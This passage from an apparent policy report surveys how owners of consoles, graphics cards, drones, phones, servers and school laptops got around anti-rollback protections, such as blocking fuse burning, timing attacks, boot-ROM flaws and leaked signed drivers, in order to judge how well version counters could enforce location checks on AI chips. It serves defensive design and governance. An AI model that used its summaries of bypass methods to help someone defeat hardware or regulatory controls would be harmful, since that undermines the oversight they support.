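Microsoft had enough fuses to blow some with every update, but this meant that ordinary owners could not go back to the previous version, even if that version had no known security hole and the new one had introduced a fault.

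### A flaw worth going back for

The Xbox 360's hypervisor is a small program with full control of the machine. Among other things, it ensures that only software signed by Microsoft runs. According to *CVE-2007-1220* in NVD, the US government's database of security flaws, hypervisor versions 4532 and 4548 failed to check some inputs properly, so an attacker with physical access could run unsigned code.

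The discoverer, writing as Anonymous Hacker (2007), in *Xbox 360 Hypervisor Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*, gives a timeline. Microsoft introduced the flaw with version 4532 on 31 October 2006, and the discoverer had unsigned code running by 16 November. Microsoft received the full details on 3 January 2007 and released a fix, version 4552, six days later. (Free60's page on the fuses numbers the fixed version 4598, but its list of releases agrees with the discoverer.)

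The flaw was in public releases for only ten weeks, and versions before 4532 did not have it, so owners who wanted to run their own programs needed one of two releases. An AI chip's owner could likewise prefer a release with a broken location check to one with no check, since the broken one might still satisfy a regulator who asked for the version number.

Microsoft began raising the system-software counter with the fix, so a console that had installed version 4552 should have been unable to start 4532 or 4548 again.

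### How owners kept or regained the flawed version

Some owners stopped the counter from rising. Burning a fuse takes a particular voltage, which on the Xbox 360 reached the processor through a small part on the circuit board, according to Free60. Anonymous Hacker's only recommendation to readers was to remove this part. The fuses worked as designed, but burning them depended on a part outside the processor, where the owner had access to everything.

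An owner who blocked fuse burning in this way probably could not update the console's software. The Xbox 360 keeps a copy of its update count in flash memory, alongside the software, and according to Free60 the console halts if this copy differs from the count in the fuses. An update that raised the stored count without burning fuses should therefore have left the console unable to start.

NVIDIA's DRIVE bootloader, by contrast, starts the new firmware even when the supply voltage is wrong for burning fuses. On an AI chip with the same rule, an owner who controlled the power supply might be able to run version 6 indefinitely and still be able to go back to version 5.

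Other owners had already installed the fix, so their counters had risen. Engadget's *eFuse blown, 360 homebrew now possible* (2007) reported in August that a group had returned such consoles to a vulnerable version with a "timing attack". In a timing attack, an attacker measures how long a device takes to reject wrong values and uses the differences to work out one it will accept. Designers can prevent this by making a comparison take the same time whatever the result. Engadget probably misunderstood the method when it wrote that the group had burned a fuse to downgrade, because burning fuses raises the counter.

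The timing weakness could still be exploited after it became public. According to Free60's list of releases, the attack still worked with version 6683, from December 2007, depending on the console's early boot software. Microsoft had raised the system-software counter several times by then, but the vulnerable check was in separate software with its own counter.

The system-software counter had another, arguably more basic weakness. Microsoft's signature did not cover the part of the flash memory that held the stored update count. Only encryption with the console's own secret key protected it. Anyone who learned that key could change the stored count to match the fuses and make the console run older system software.

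Learning the key was difficult at first, and Engadget called it "nearly impossible" in 2007. But an owner who had once run their own code on a console could read its fuses, including the ones that held the key. The system-software counter then no longer prevented downgrades on that console. Each console had a different key, so reading one did not help owners of other consoles.

The version number of the Xbox 360's early boot software was inside the signed part. According to Free60, even an owner with the console's key could not alter it, because the signature check would then fail. The console's other counter was not protected by a signature, and an owner with the key could get around it. This difference shows why a security version number that is compared with fuses should be under the manufacturer's signature, as it is in all the designs in the earlier sections that make this comparison.

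Microsoft's servers also blocked consoles that went back to the old software from connecting to Xbox Live, the company's online gaming service, according to Engadget. Many games also carried an update that the console had to install before the game would run. Owners who kept the flawed version therefore gave up online play and many new releases, and this may have kept more consoles up to date than the fuses did. To get the same effect, an AI chip maker would have to withhold something its customers needed as much from chips running old firmware.

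### The update of August 2009

By 2009, hobbyists had found another way to run their own code on the Xbox 360, which worked as soon as the console was switched on. Microsoft responded on 11 August with an update that replaced the early boot software. Domke and Steil (2009) wrote in *Dangerous Xbox 360 Update Killing Homebrew* that no earlier update had changed this software, and that a failure during the update would break a console beyond repair.

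Installing the update raised the counter for the early boot software, and Free60 says an updated console could not be returned to the vulnerable state, even with the console's key. The public record shows no general way to run unsigned code on an updated console until 2011, when hobbyists found a fault attack, which disturbs the processor at a critical moment during start-up. The attack worked with any version of the system software on all but the last hardware revision, so owners of those consoles no longer needed an old version. In 2024 a researcher found another hypervisor flaw, in the newest release.

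Domke and Steil also warned that the update would disable many consoles. Based on other products, they estimated that about one bootloader update in a thousand fails, and they predicted that this rate would break tens of thousands of Xbox 360s. They advised all owners not to install the update. They led the Free60 project, which was about to release the attack that the update blocked, so they had an obvious interest in making it seem dangerous, but their reasoning about the risk of replacing early boot software was sound.

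Other updates have reportedly broken consoles whose owners had done nothing wrong. One released around 1 November 2006 reportedly left some Xbox 360s unable to start, and an owner in California filed a class action against Microsoft that ended in a confidential settlement. Judging by its date, the update was probably version 4532, which also introduced the hypervisor flaw. Nintendo World Report (2009) covered a similar problem with an update for Nintendo's Wii, which bricked some unmodified consoles. A reader commenting on the story blamed the replacement of an early stage of the boot software.

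Hobbyists soon removed some of the disadvantages of refusing the August update. In October, Hackaday's *FreeBOOT Gives The Xbox 360 JTAG Hack New Life* (2009) reported on a program that let a console run newer system software and still restart into the older version when its owner wanted to use the flaw. Engadget had suggested two years earlier that such a "dual kernel" arrangement might let downgraded consoles back onto Xbox Live.

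A check on the version currently running would miss this, so Petrie wanted reports to include the oldest acceptable version. But such a report would have to come from a part of the chip that the owner's code couldn't control.

### Nintendo Switch: an expected count for every version

The Switch runs on a Tegra X1, a processor made by NVIDIA. JonLuca, in *How the Nintendo Switch prevents downgrades by irreparably blowing its own fuses*, describes a simple rule. Each firmware version has a number of burned fuses that it expects to find. Call that number *e*, and call the number actually burned *b*. The bootloader compares them at start-up:

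- If *b* > *e*, the console has run newer firmware before, and it refuses to start.
- If *b* = *e*, it starts normally.
- If *b* < *e*, it burns the missing *e* − *b* fuses and then goes on.

JonLuca's table of expected counts runs from version 1.0.0 to 10.0.4. Take a console that has been running version 9.0.1 and so has 11 burned fuses. Here is what it would do with some of the versions in the table:

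| Firmware | Fuses expected | Console with 11 burned fuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0.0 | 1 | Refuses to start |
| 7.0.0 to 8.0.1 | 9 | Refuses to start |
| 8.1.0 | 10 | Refuses to start |
| 9.0.0 to 9.0.1 | 11 | Starts |
| 9.1.0 to 9.2.0 | 12 | Burns one fuse, then starts |
| 10.0.0 to 10.0.4 | 13 | Burns two fuses, then starts |

The owner can still go back from 9.0.1 to 9.0.0, because both expect 11 blown fuses. Nintendo raised the number less often than it released firmware, so some older versions stayed usable for a while. It once raised the number for a minor release, 6.2.0, and then raised it again for 7.0.0. According to the documentation of *FuseCheck*, a program for reading a Switch's fuses, the number had reached 22 by version 21.0.0, or about one for each major version. The count is spread over two groups of fuses, and many fuses are still unused.

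The Switch also counters the trick Xbox 360 owners used to stop fuses from burning. Switchbrew's *Fuses*, a page from a wiki on the console's internals, explains that after an update the console rechecks the fuse count and halts if the new fuses haven't been burned. An owner could still block the burning and stay on old firmware, but could not use the new version.

A similar rule would be useful on an AI chip. If version 6 can't run until the counter has risen to 2, then a genuine report that the chip is running version 6 also proves that the counter has risen. The drawback in a data centre is that a chip whose fuses failed to burn for an innocent reason would be out of service until somebody repaired or replaced it.

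The bootloader in each Switch firmware version contains the number of burned fuses it expects, so the downgrade check appears to be a self-check like the one in NVIDIA's Falcon firmware. It works on the Switch because even version 1.0.0 expected a burned fuse.

JonLuca's table also has a column for non-retail consoles, such as those used by developers. These require no burned fuses up to version 2.3.0 and only one from 3.0.0 onwards. Developers have good reason to move between versions, but anyone who obtained such a console could downgrade it much further than a retail console. Prototype AI chips and engineering samples might need the same flexibility, and a licensing scheme would have to track where they went.

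### A flaw before the check

Owners of first-generation Switch consoles found they could bypass these protections. Before the bootloader starts, the Tegra processor runs permanent code that NVIDIA built into the chip. ReSwitched, a group that studied the Switch's security, reported a flaw in this code that let someone with physical access to the console run their own programs with the highest privileges.

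The comparison of *b* with *e* comes later, in Nintendo's bootloader. An owner who took control before that point could load firmware another way and skip the comparison. A console with 11 burned fuses could then start version 1.0.0 without any change to the fuses.

ReSwitched stressed that the vulnerable code can't be changed on consoles that customers already have. Nintendo could keep releasing firmware and burning fuses, but no update could fix the flaw. Because the flaw was in NVIDIA's code, it also affected many other devices with Tegra processors.

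Nintendo needed new hardware to fix the flaw. JonLuca reports that later consoles, code-named Mariko, have the fix built in. Some of them may still have left the factory with vulnerable firmware, though, and he expected many consoles on version 8.0.1 or below to become hackable to some degree. The firmware version and the fuse counter therefore mattered again for owners of these later consoles. The expected number of burned fuses rises from nine in version 8.0.1 to ten in version 8.1.0, so anyone who installed 8.1.0 could no longer go back to a version that might have had a usable flaw.

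The security processor in NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell AI chips also starts from permanent code, and a comparable flaw there could make any later version check useless on every chip of that model already sold. A separate security chip that checked the firmware first, like the CEC on the H100 NVL, might limit the damage, depending on where the flaw was. The manufacturer could not count on recalling chips already abroad.

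### Four kinds of failure

Downgrade prevention can also fail through features that the manufacturer added on purpose. Sony's PlayStation 3 had a service mode in which repair technicians could install older firmware. Hobbyists learned to imitate the tool that activated this mode, which let owners install older firmware too. Even a sound version check would not have stopped them, because the console treated the request as authorised.

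The three consoles between them provide examples of four different failures:

| Failure | Example | What a better design would need |
|---|---|---|
| The counter did not advance | Xbox 360 owners blocked fuse burning or refused updates | A minimum set in the factory, and new firmware that won't run until the counter rises |
| Someone defeated the comparison | The Xbox 360 timing attack, and changes to the unsigned update count | A comparison that always takes the same time, and a version number covered by the signature |
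| The comparing code never ran | Early Switch consoles | Permanent start-up code tested thoroughly before manufacture |
| Someone abused an authorised exception | The PlayStation 3's service mode | Authorisation for one chip at a time, with a fresh challenge |

These failures differ in how easily the manufacturer can recover. After the timing attack, Microsoft could replace the software with the weak comparison and raise a counter so that the old copy stopped working. An update may also fix an abused exception if the code that grants it can be replaced. An update can't fix a flaw in permanent code, and if a counter never rose because the owner never updated, the manufacturer may never be able to raise it.

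An attestation report can reveal a counter that hasn't advanced, as long as the chip includes its minimum version in the report. The other failures are harder to detect this way. An early Switch running old firmware had a normal fuse count, so a report containing only the count would not have shown the problem. A regulator would need a measurement of the running firmware, taken by hardware the flaw did not affect.

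Some of these failures can happen without an attack. DRIVE's counter doesn't advance unless someone burns the opt-in fuse, and Caliptra never runs the comparison if someone burns its disable fuse. Android's unlocking is an authorised exception.

### From one console to thousands of chips

A hobbyist needs only one console to work. An AI company that wanted to escape a location check would need to downgrade most of a large cluster, so the cost of repeating an attack matters as much as the cost of finding it. If finding the attack costs *F* and applying it to each chip costs *m*, then for *N* chips the total is

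*F* + *N* × *m*

On the Xbox 360, *m* was fairly high because an attacker had to open each console to remove a part and needed a key unique to that console. It was much lower on the early Switch, because all the consoles shared the same permanent code and the attack needed no secret from each one.

Even a high *m* may not deter the owner of an AI cluster. Suppose an attack takes a technician one hour per chip. Attacking 10,000 chips would then take one person about five years, or a team of 20 about three months. The numbers are invented, but the labour would cost little compared with the chips. If the attack destroyed one chip in a thousand, the owner would lose ten, which might also be acceptable. An unreliable attack would be a bigger problem for the owner than for a hobbyist, who can restart a console until the attack succeeds, because a training run depends on thousands of chips working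 together for weeks.

A regulator can inspect thousands of chips in one data centre more easily than consoles in people's homes, and removing a part from a circuit board leaves physical evidence. A company may also have more to lose than a hobbyist if it needs the manufacturer's support or wants to buy more chips. These advantages mostly disappear if the chips were smuggled or a government is helping the owner.

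Published accounts also cover successful attacks more than protections that held. The Xbox 360's counter for early boot software seems to have worked after August 2009, but Free60's account of the fuses gives it only one sentence. The timing attack and the Switch flaw are therefore not a representative sample of how downgrade protection performs. They also do not show how well the Xbox One, PlayStation 5 or Switch 2 would resist similar attacks, since those consoles have different designs.

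There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because people with a private attack may use it for months before anyone else finds out. Anonymous Hacker had a working attack 104 days before publishing the details. ReSwitched noted that other groups seemed to have the Switch exploit or an equivalent, and that one of them had announced plans to sell it. Hobbyists want credit for their work, and many eventually publish, but a company that had found a way to run its AI chips without the location check would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

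## Deployed systems: restrictions that owners tried to undo with older software

Console owners mostly wanted old firmware for its security holes. Owners of graphics cards, drones, phones and school laptops have looked for other official software that lacked a restriction or enforced it badly. Their position is closer to that of an AI company that prefers firmware version 5 to version 6. Often they didn't need to find a flaw, because the maker had already written and signed the software they wanted.

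### NVIDIA's mining limiter

In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards that NVIDIA had designed for gamers. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) announced that the drivers for NVIDIA's new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by around 50 per cent. NVIDIA also introduced a separate range of processors for miners.

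The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February with the limiter in place. NVIDIA did not restrict earlier models, and it told PC Gamer that it would not slow down cards people had already bought (*Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*). Limiting only a new model made downgrades easier to prevent, because the RTX 3060 had no unrestricted driver to go back to. When a reader of the hardware site AnandTech asked what would stop miners from using an older driver, editor Ryan Smith replied that every earlier driver for the card had included the limiter.

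In March, NVIDIA gave software developers and members of Microsoft's Windows testing programme a development driver, version 470.05, that did not enforce the RTX 3060's cryptocurrency mining limit. Two hardware sites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, tested it and found that the card could mine at full speed. An NVIDIA spokesman told TechRadar, for *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*, that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and that the company had removed it. By then, many copies were already on other sites, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*.

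NVIDIA could not make those copies stop working. Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the card relied on signature checks to block modified drivers, but this driver had a genuine signature and no expiry date. He expected Windows miners to be able to use it indefinitely. Petrie warns of the same problem with flawed releases of AI chip firmware.

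The damage was limited, partly by luck. The driver ran only on Windows, whereas industrial miners preferred Linux. Some of the limiter's other checks still worked, such as one on how the card was connected to the computer. But Smith estimated that an unrestricted card could make about $5 a day in profit, so miners had good reason to keep a copy of the driver.

### A newer driver with a lower number

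NVIDIA closed this route only for cards it had not yet shipped. On 29 April it released driver 466.27, with an updated limiter, and stated that RTX 3060s shipped from mid-May would require it. (HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms Upgraded GeForce RTX Anti-Crypto Mining Limiter Coming In Mid-May* gives the number as 466.24.)

The numbers look as if they are in the wrong order. NVIDIA develops several branches of its driver at once, so 466.27 was newer than the faulty 470.05. A rule that simply compared release numbers would have let the faulty driver through:

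470.05 > 466.27

A separate security version number would have avoided this, but the public accounts do not reveal whether NVIDIA used one here.

They describe two other changes. The first was to the card's device ID, a number the computer uses to identify the installed model. HotHardware reports that the original cards had the ID 2503 and the revised ones 2504, so owners of revised cards could not simply install driver 470.05. At least one miner with a revised card found that the old driver did not work.

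The second change was in the card's own firmware. In May, *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reported that the revised firmware required a minimum driver version, which was 466.71 for three other models about to get the limiter. NVIDIA gave few technical details, but Smith had already guessed in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021) that NVIDIA had probably burned a fuse or two in the new cards so that they would reject older firmware, and that the newer firmware would require a newer driver, which would enforce the limit.

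If Smith was right, each layer stopped the owner from replacing the next with an older copy. The same arrangement would suit an AI chip whose location check runs partly in a driver on the host computer.

Cards sold between 25 February and mid-May could still use driver 470.05. NVIDIA did not label the revised RTX 3060s differently, so buyers could not tell from the box which version they were getting.

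NVIDIA was more open about the other models, which had originally gone on sale without a limiter. It labelled the limited versions "Lite Hash Rate" on boxes and in shop listings, and Wuebbling promised in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the limit would not apply to cards people already owned. Adding the restriction before sale therefore made it harder to undo and easier to defend to customers, but left the older cards unrestricted.

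The new minimum version seems to have stopped miners from using the old driver to avoid the limiter, but they later got around the limiter with special software. After Ethereum stopped using mining, NVIDIA removed the limiter in driver 522.25. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported the removal, and PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* confirmed it with a test.

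### DJI's flight limits

NVIDIA sold the RTX 3060 with its limiter from the start, but DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, added and changed restrictions on drones that people were already flying. DJI's geofencing system, introduced in 2013, used satellite positioning to keep drones out of places such as airports and prisons. DJI also limited how high the drones could fly.

In May 2017, DJI told customers outside China that they would soon have to log in once after updating (DJI, 2017). If they installed the new firmware without logging in, the drone would lose its live camera picture and could fly no more than 50 metres away and 30 metres up. DJI said the login ensured that each drone used the right map data and flight functions for its region. Owners who disliked the requirement had a reason to keep the old firmware and app.

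In July, SiliconANGLE's *DJI updates drone software to prevent flight restriction hacking* (2017) reported that hobbyists were already sharing ways around the flight limits online and that a Russian company was selling modifications. Murison (2017), in *DJI Issues Firmware Update to Prevent Hackers Evading Geo*, thought many of the people involved enjoyed the challenge or resented the restrictions on principle.

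DJI responded with a firmware update for all its drones. It said the update fixed the reported problems and that it would release further fixes "without further announcement". This made it harder for hobbyists to know which update would close a loophole, but it also gave anyone who relied on one a reason to distrust every update.

### From missing downloads to a version floor

For a time, DJI's own software let owners reinstall the previous firmware version, so a fix was not much use. The owner who started the forum thread *DJI has removed firmware downgrade feature* remembered choosing from about three older versions in DJI's app. The option later disappeared from the app, and the old versions disappeared from DJI's desktop program.

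Owners had to guess why the rollbacks had disappeared. In another thread, *Assistant 2 Firmware roll backs disappeared?*, one thought DJI wanted every drone on the same firmware for future no-fly zones, and another suspected a response to "the Russian hack". A commercial operator in the UK had to update because flying with old firmware would leave him uninsured if something went wrong, so DJI did not need to enforce the update in his case.

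DJI Tony, an administrator on the company's forum, later said that owners may use any version the desktop program still offers, but that DJI sometimes removes old versions from its server and owners cannot then go back to them.

In *Downgrade to 1.00.0600 (3+ versions back ?)*, a thread on a forum for owners of the Spark, a small DJI drone, webvan wanted a firmware version older than the three that DJI still offered. Another member replied that unofficial software gave full control over upgrades and downgrades. If that was true, the drone still accepted old firmware that DJI had stopped distributing. DJI's restriction seems similar to Apple's refusal to approve old iPhone software, but it may have been much weaker, because a drone that checks only the signature will accept a saved copy.

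Owners wanted old firmware for different reasons. One owner, webvan, complained of an unstable video picture, although he was using a modified version of the app. PowersFilms, who had bought a Mavic 2 Pro, wanted to get around updated no-fly zones that covered most of his usual flying spots. DJI's app offered him one older version, but he wanted to go further back, and the unofficial program he tried got stuck partway through. He could not tell whether the drone had rejected the firmware or the program had failed. Posts like these are evidence of what owners wanted and which options they could see, but not of how many people downgraded or why most of them did.

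DJI's later documents describe firmer limits. DJI's *Phantom 4 Pro/Pro+ V2.0 Release Notes* (2019) warned that the firmware could not return to a previous version after the 24 October 2018 update. Notes for two Mavic 3 models instead set a floor on how far back users could go. An updated aircraft could not return to version 09.00.05.05 or earlier, and its remote controller had a separate floor (DJI, 2024). DJI has published a similar floor for the remote controller of its newer Matrice 4 drones.

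"Cannot revert" is stronger than NVIDIA's "not supported", but it still does not identify what prevents the downgrade. DJI's *Drone Security White Paper* attributes the protection to a "hardware-based anti-rollback mechanism" in the update system. Elsewhere it mentions one-time programmable memory and protected flash memory, but it does not say whether either holds the minimum version.

The check for old firmware appears in the discussion of updates, while the discussion of secure boot covers only signatures and encryption. DJI may therefore run the check only during installation, which would be weaker than the start-up check that NVIDIA describes for the H100 NVL.

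OnDefend's *DJI Drone Security Assessment 2026* (2026), a summary that DJI published in May 2026, lists downgrade attempts among the outside security company's tests of two drones, the Air 3S and Matrice 4E. It gives no separate result for those attempts, so it does not settle the question. The following month, sUAS News' *Inside the DJI Trust Center* (2026) criticised DJI for presenting tests of limited scope as proof that its products were secure.

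### When the maker drops the rule

From 13 January 2025, DJI (2025) replaced its own map data in the United States with official data and turned the no-fly zones into warnings, so most American drone owners ultimately did not need old firmware to fly there. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* confirmed that the app would no longer block flights in those zones. DJI had begun making the same change in the UK and several EU countries a year earlier.

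DJI said that regulators had never required geofencing and that pilots were responsible for where they flew. It also admitted that the old system burdened people who had permission to fly. Even pilots with instant approval through the US aviation authority's automated system had to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to review the request. The delays affected businesses and public safety agencies, including some doing lifesaving work.

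A version floor could not have kept the no-fly zones in place, because DJI itself decided to remove them. A government that wanted a location check to last would have to require the check by law or ensure that the chip maker could not withdraw it alone.

DJI delivered the change as new map data, which owners accepted through a message in the app. The equivalent for an AI chip might be a list of permitted countries stored separately from the firmware. A chip could then run the newest firmware with an outdated list, so the list would need a minimum version too.

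### Google's battery updates

Google had a stronger reason to restrict its phones, because their batteries could overheat. In 2025 it released updates that reduced the usable battery capacity of many Pixel 4a phones and, later that year, of Pixel 6a phones with heavily used batteries. Australia's consumer regulator treated the Pixel 4a update as a product recall and warned of a risk of fire and burns.

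Owners complained that their phones now needed charging much more often. Some looked for the earlier software, but Google had removed the official ways to reinstall it. For the Pixel 4a, it took the older system images off its download site. As with DJI's drones, this did not affect copies people had saved. A stored minimum version would have been more effective, but blocked downgrades have also left some phones bricked.

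Google offered compensation to affected owners, which probably made some of them more willing to accept the update. Even with compensation, an owner whose phone had never overheated might still prefer the longer battery life and take the risk. An AI company might likewise decide that removing a location check is worth the risk, but most of that risk would fall on other people.

### Chromebooks that belong to a school

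The person who wants older software on a Chromebook, a laptop that runs Google's ChromeOS, is often not its owner. A school can enrol its Chromebooks in a management system that controls which websites and programs pupils can use. Some pupils want to unenrol their Chromebooks, and an older version of ChromeOS may contain a flaw that lets them.

To prevent this, the Chromebook stores a minimum version in its security chip. At startup, the firmware compares this minimum with a signed version number in the core of ChromeOS and does not start any version below the minimum. This is the same *s* ≥ *c* check as in the fuse designs. Reinstalling ChromeOS or erasing the disk does not change the stored minimum, so a pupil who wipes the laptop still can't start the vulnerable version.

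A pupil can keep the old version by never updating, which is also possible on devices with a fuse counter. Schools can make this difficult because a laptop that stays offline is of little use in class, and staff can see which machines have stopped updating.

The school also owns the laptops and can ask for them back. A regulator would not usually have that power over AI chips in a private data centre, and certainly not over smuggled ones.

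### What closed the way back

The makers used four methods, sometimes together:

| Method | Example | Does a saved copy still work? | What about devices already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Including the restriction before sale | The first RTX 3060 | There is no unrestricted copy, unless the maker releases one by mistake | Older models stay unrestricted |
| Tying new hardware to newer software | The revised RTX 3060 | Not on the new hardware | They can still use the old software |
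| Withdrawing downloads | NVIDIA's faulty driver, the Pixel 4a and some DJI firmware | Yes, if the device accepts it | They are covered only if the owner has no copy |
| Raising a stored minimum | Chromebooks and, by DJI's account, its newer drones | No, once the minimum has risen | They are covered once they install the update |

Withdrawing downloads was the weakest of these. It stops people who would have used the maker's own tool and don't want to search elsewhere for older firmware, which may be enough to stop most phone and drone owners. It would hardly delay an AI company, which could routinely save every firmware release before it had any reason to downgrade.

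Including the restriction before sale worked better, because owners had no older software to go back to. For an AI chip, the equivalent is Petrie's proposal to raise the counter in the factory. The manufacturer would also have to keep its own development software away from customers. NVIDIA's faulty driver was an internal version with a signature that ordinary cards accepted. Signing such versions with a separate key that only development hardware accepts would be safer, because a leaked copy would not start on a customer's chip.

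None of that helps with chips already in use. NVIDIA sold the RTX 3060 for only 11 weeks before changing it, yet made no attempt to apply the new rule to the cards already sold. Of the four methods, only raising a stored minimum version can reliably prevent downgrades on a device someone already has, and it depends on the owner installing the update. A school can insist on the update, and the risk of losing his insurance apparently persuaded one drone pilot to install it.

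## Laboratory tests and surveys of rollback protection

Makers rarely disclose in product documents whether they have ever raised a device's version counter. Security researchers can find out by reverse-engineering the firmware or trying to load an old version. Their tests on phones, servers, PCs and a microcontroller also give some idea of what an attack costs and whether defeating the protection on one device makes the next one cheaper to attack.

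### Counters that phone makers never raised

Android phones handle fingerprints, PINs and payments in "trusted applications", small signed programs that run in an isolated part of the processor. The phone keeps these programs in ordinary storage and loads them when needed, so an attacker who controls Android can supply an old copy. A loader in the isolated part checks the program's signature and, on systems that support rollback protection, compares its version with a counter kept for that program.

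*Spill the TeA* (Busch, Mao and Payer, 2024) surveyed how phone makers use these counters. The survey covered 1,330 firmware images for 51 phone models from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Transsion, which together had more than 65 per cent of the Android market. The images contained 35,541 copies of trusted applications, 293 of them distinct. The researchers read the version number in each copy and matched the copies against 37 publicly known flaws.

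All 190 counter increases found in the study were on Samsung phones, and only 22 blocked a version with a known flaw. With the newest firmware installed, 29 of the 51 models (57 per cent) would still load at least one application version with a publicly known flaw.

That share probably understates the problem. Another 16 models counted as safe only because nobody had published a flaw in their applications, and their makers had never raised a counter either. Excluding those models, the share is 29 out of 35, or 83 per cent. When Busch and colleagues tested a Xiaomi phone with no published flaws, it loaded every old application they gave it.

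Some of these phones could not block downgrades because their application format has no version counter. Others use Kinibi, which has one, but Oppo and Vivo never raised the counter on the Kinibi phones they sold, so it gave no protection. NVIDIA's one-line claim for the H100 NVL does not rule out that its counter is never raised either.

Samsung raised its counters, but 16 of its 22 surveyed models were still open to rollback. On one older group of phones, the counter had risen, on average, by the day a flaw became public. On a later group, the average delay was 245 days. These averages leave out flaws for which Samsung never raised the counter. Samsung raised counters regularly on its newest models. It told the researchers that it could not extend the protection to the older phones they had reported because this would require a huge update that included its internal infrastructure. An AI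 chip maker that put off the same work until its chips were on sale might have the same difficulty.

To check that the weaknesses were real, the researchers tried loading old applications on fully updated phones. A Galaxy S9, a Galaxy S10 and a Xiaomi Redmi 9A accepted all the vulnerable versions except one, whose counter Samsung had raised. On the S10 and the Redmi, the researchers then took control of an old application. The Redmi also accepted an application that Xiaomi had never shipped on that model, so one vulnerable release could endanger other Xiaomi models.

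Raising a counter on only some models can also help attackers target the others. After fixing a critical flaw in a video-protection application, Samsung raised the counter on the Galaxy A10 but not on the S10, A40 or S20, which used the same code. Anyone comparing firmware could see from the A10 which old version to try on the other phones. An AI chip maker that blocked version 5 on a single model would give owners of its other models the same information. Busch and colleagues recommend raising the counters on all affected products before announcing a flaw. They also want security notices to state when a counter has been raised, which would give a regulator information that NVIDIA's published documents lack.

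The 57 per cent is a share of phone models and is weak evidence about the share of phones in use. The researchers added some models because others had already audited them, which makes known flaws more likely in the sample. They left out Google, whose newer Pixel phones do not load trusted applications separately. *Not To Be Trusted*, a later talk at a CCC hacker conference, still described missing rollback protection on Android as widespread.

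### A server key that outlived the fix

In *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019) examined the Naples generation of AMD's EPYC server processors and the original SEV encryption, the forerunner of SEV-SNP. They found a flaw in the firmware of the chip's security processor that let them run their own code on it. AMD had already released a fix, but the chip accepted any firmware AMD had signed, so the researchers could reinstall the flawed version.

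The researchers used the flaw to extract the private keys that identify three processors. To prove this without publishing the keys, they used them to sign the title of their paper, and anyone could check the signatures against AMD's certificates. An attacker would not always need physical access to the server, since some motherboards accepted altered firmware through their normal update process.

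The chip calculated its key from a secret in its fuses and nothing else:

key = KDF(fuse secret)

A key derivation function (KDF) turns a secret into a key. The processor's KDF did not use the firmware version as an input, so a key extracted through old firmware stayed valid for the life of the processor.

The key could also be used to attack other machines. A dishonest cloud company could use it to pass off any server as a genuine AMD machine with encryption switched on. An attacker inside an honest company could use it to pose as the destination when a fully updated server moved a customer's virtual machine, and obtain the virtual machine's contents. Buhren and colleagues presented both attacks as designs and did not report trying them on a commercial cloud.

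AMD could block the old firmware by revoking the key that had signed it. The researchers checked ten firmware images from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had done so. Revocation also would not have cancelled identity keys already extracted. The researchers proposed including the firmware versions in the key calculation. AMD later did this with SEV-SNP's version-bound keys, and also added the committed version.

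After those changes, attackers targeted the secret from which the chip derives its keys. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) describes an attack that disturbed the voltage of the security processor on all three generations of AMD chips that then supported SEV. The researchers could then run their own firmware on that processor, extract the chip's secrets and calculate a valid key for any firmware version. This attack needed physical access to a chip, but Shen and Qin later achieved the same result on one of these generations with software alone. A buyer who accepted the risk of a physical attack in 2021 could therefore have faced a remote one five years later.

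### An updater that installs old components

After BlackLotus, Microsoft strengthened secure boot against downgrades. Alon Leviev, a researcher at the security company SafeBreach, wondered whether the rest of Windows had similar protection. His conference presentation, *Windows Downdate* (2024), describes a tool he built that takes over the Windows Update process and makes it install old versions of critical components. According to Leviev, this reintroduced dozens of flaws that Microsoft had already fixed. He also found a flaw that let an attacker without administrator rights benefit from a downgrade.

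SC Media's *Windows Downdate attack totally undermines Windows security; fix not yet ready* reported that Microsoft had no patch when Leviev presented the work in August 2024, but offered steps to reduce the risk. Microsoft later fixed one of the flaws, which affected the part of Windows that isolates sensitive functions in virtual machines. In October, SafeBreach's *An Update on Windows Downdate* (2024) reported that the tool could still restore an old bypass of Windows' driver signature check, even on fully patched computers.

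Microsoft's position on administrators may explain why that route stayed open. The company mainly commits to fixing flaws that cross what it calls a security boundary. Its published criteria did not count an administrator taking control of the kernel, the core of Windows, as crossing one. That rule is defensible for a PC, whose administrator is usually its owner or works for the owner. On an AI server, the administrator works for the company that may want to remove the location check. A regulator would need to find out whether the chip maker treats a downgrade by the owner as a flaw.

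Leviev's work shows what is possible on Windows but does not measure how many computers are exposed. The attack targets the operating system, so it would not lower a counter inside a chip. It matters most for governance features that run partly in a driver on the host computer, because a server could appear fully updated while still running an old component.

### Physical tests of one-time programmable memory

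None of these software attacks tampered with the fuses. The British computer maker Raspberry Pi invited people to attack the one-time programmable memory of its RP2350 microcontroller directly. This memory stores the chip's 48-step version counter and other security settings. In August 2024, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to retrieve a secret number from it within a month. Nobody did, and in September the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year (Raspberry Pi, *RP2350 Hacking Challenge*, 2024).

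Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, published in January 2025, announced four successful entries, and the company paid the full $20,000 for each. Hextree, a security firm that Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip, found a fifth approach. All five required physical access to the chip.

| Who | Equipment or method | Result | Remedy at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Interrupting the memory's power supply | The chip misread its security settings and allowed debugging | None for existing chips |
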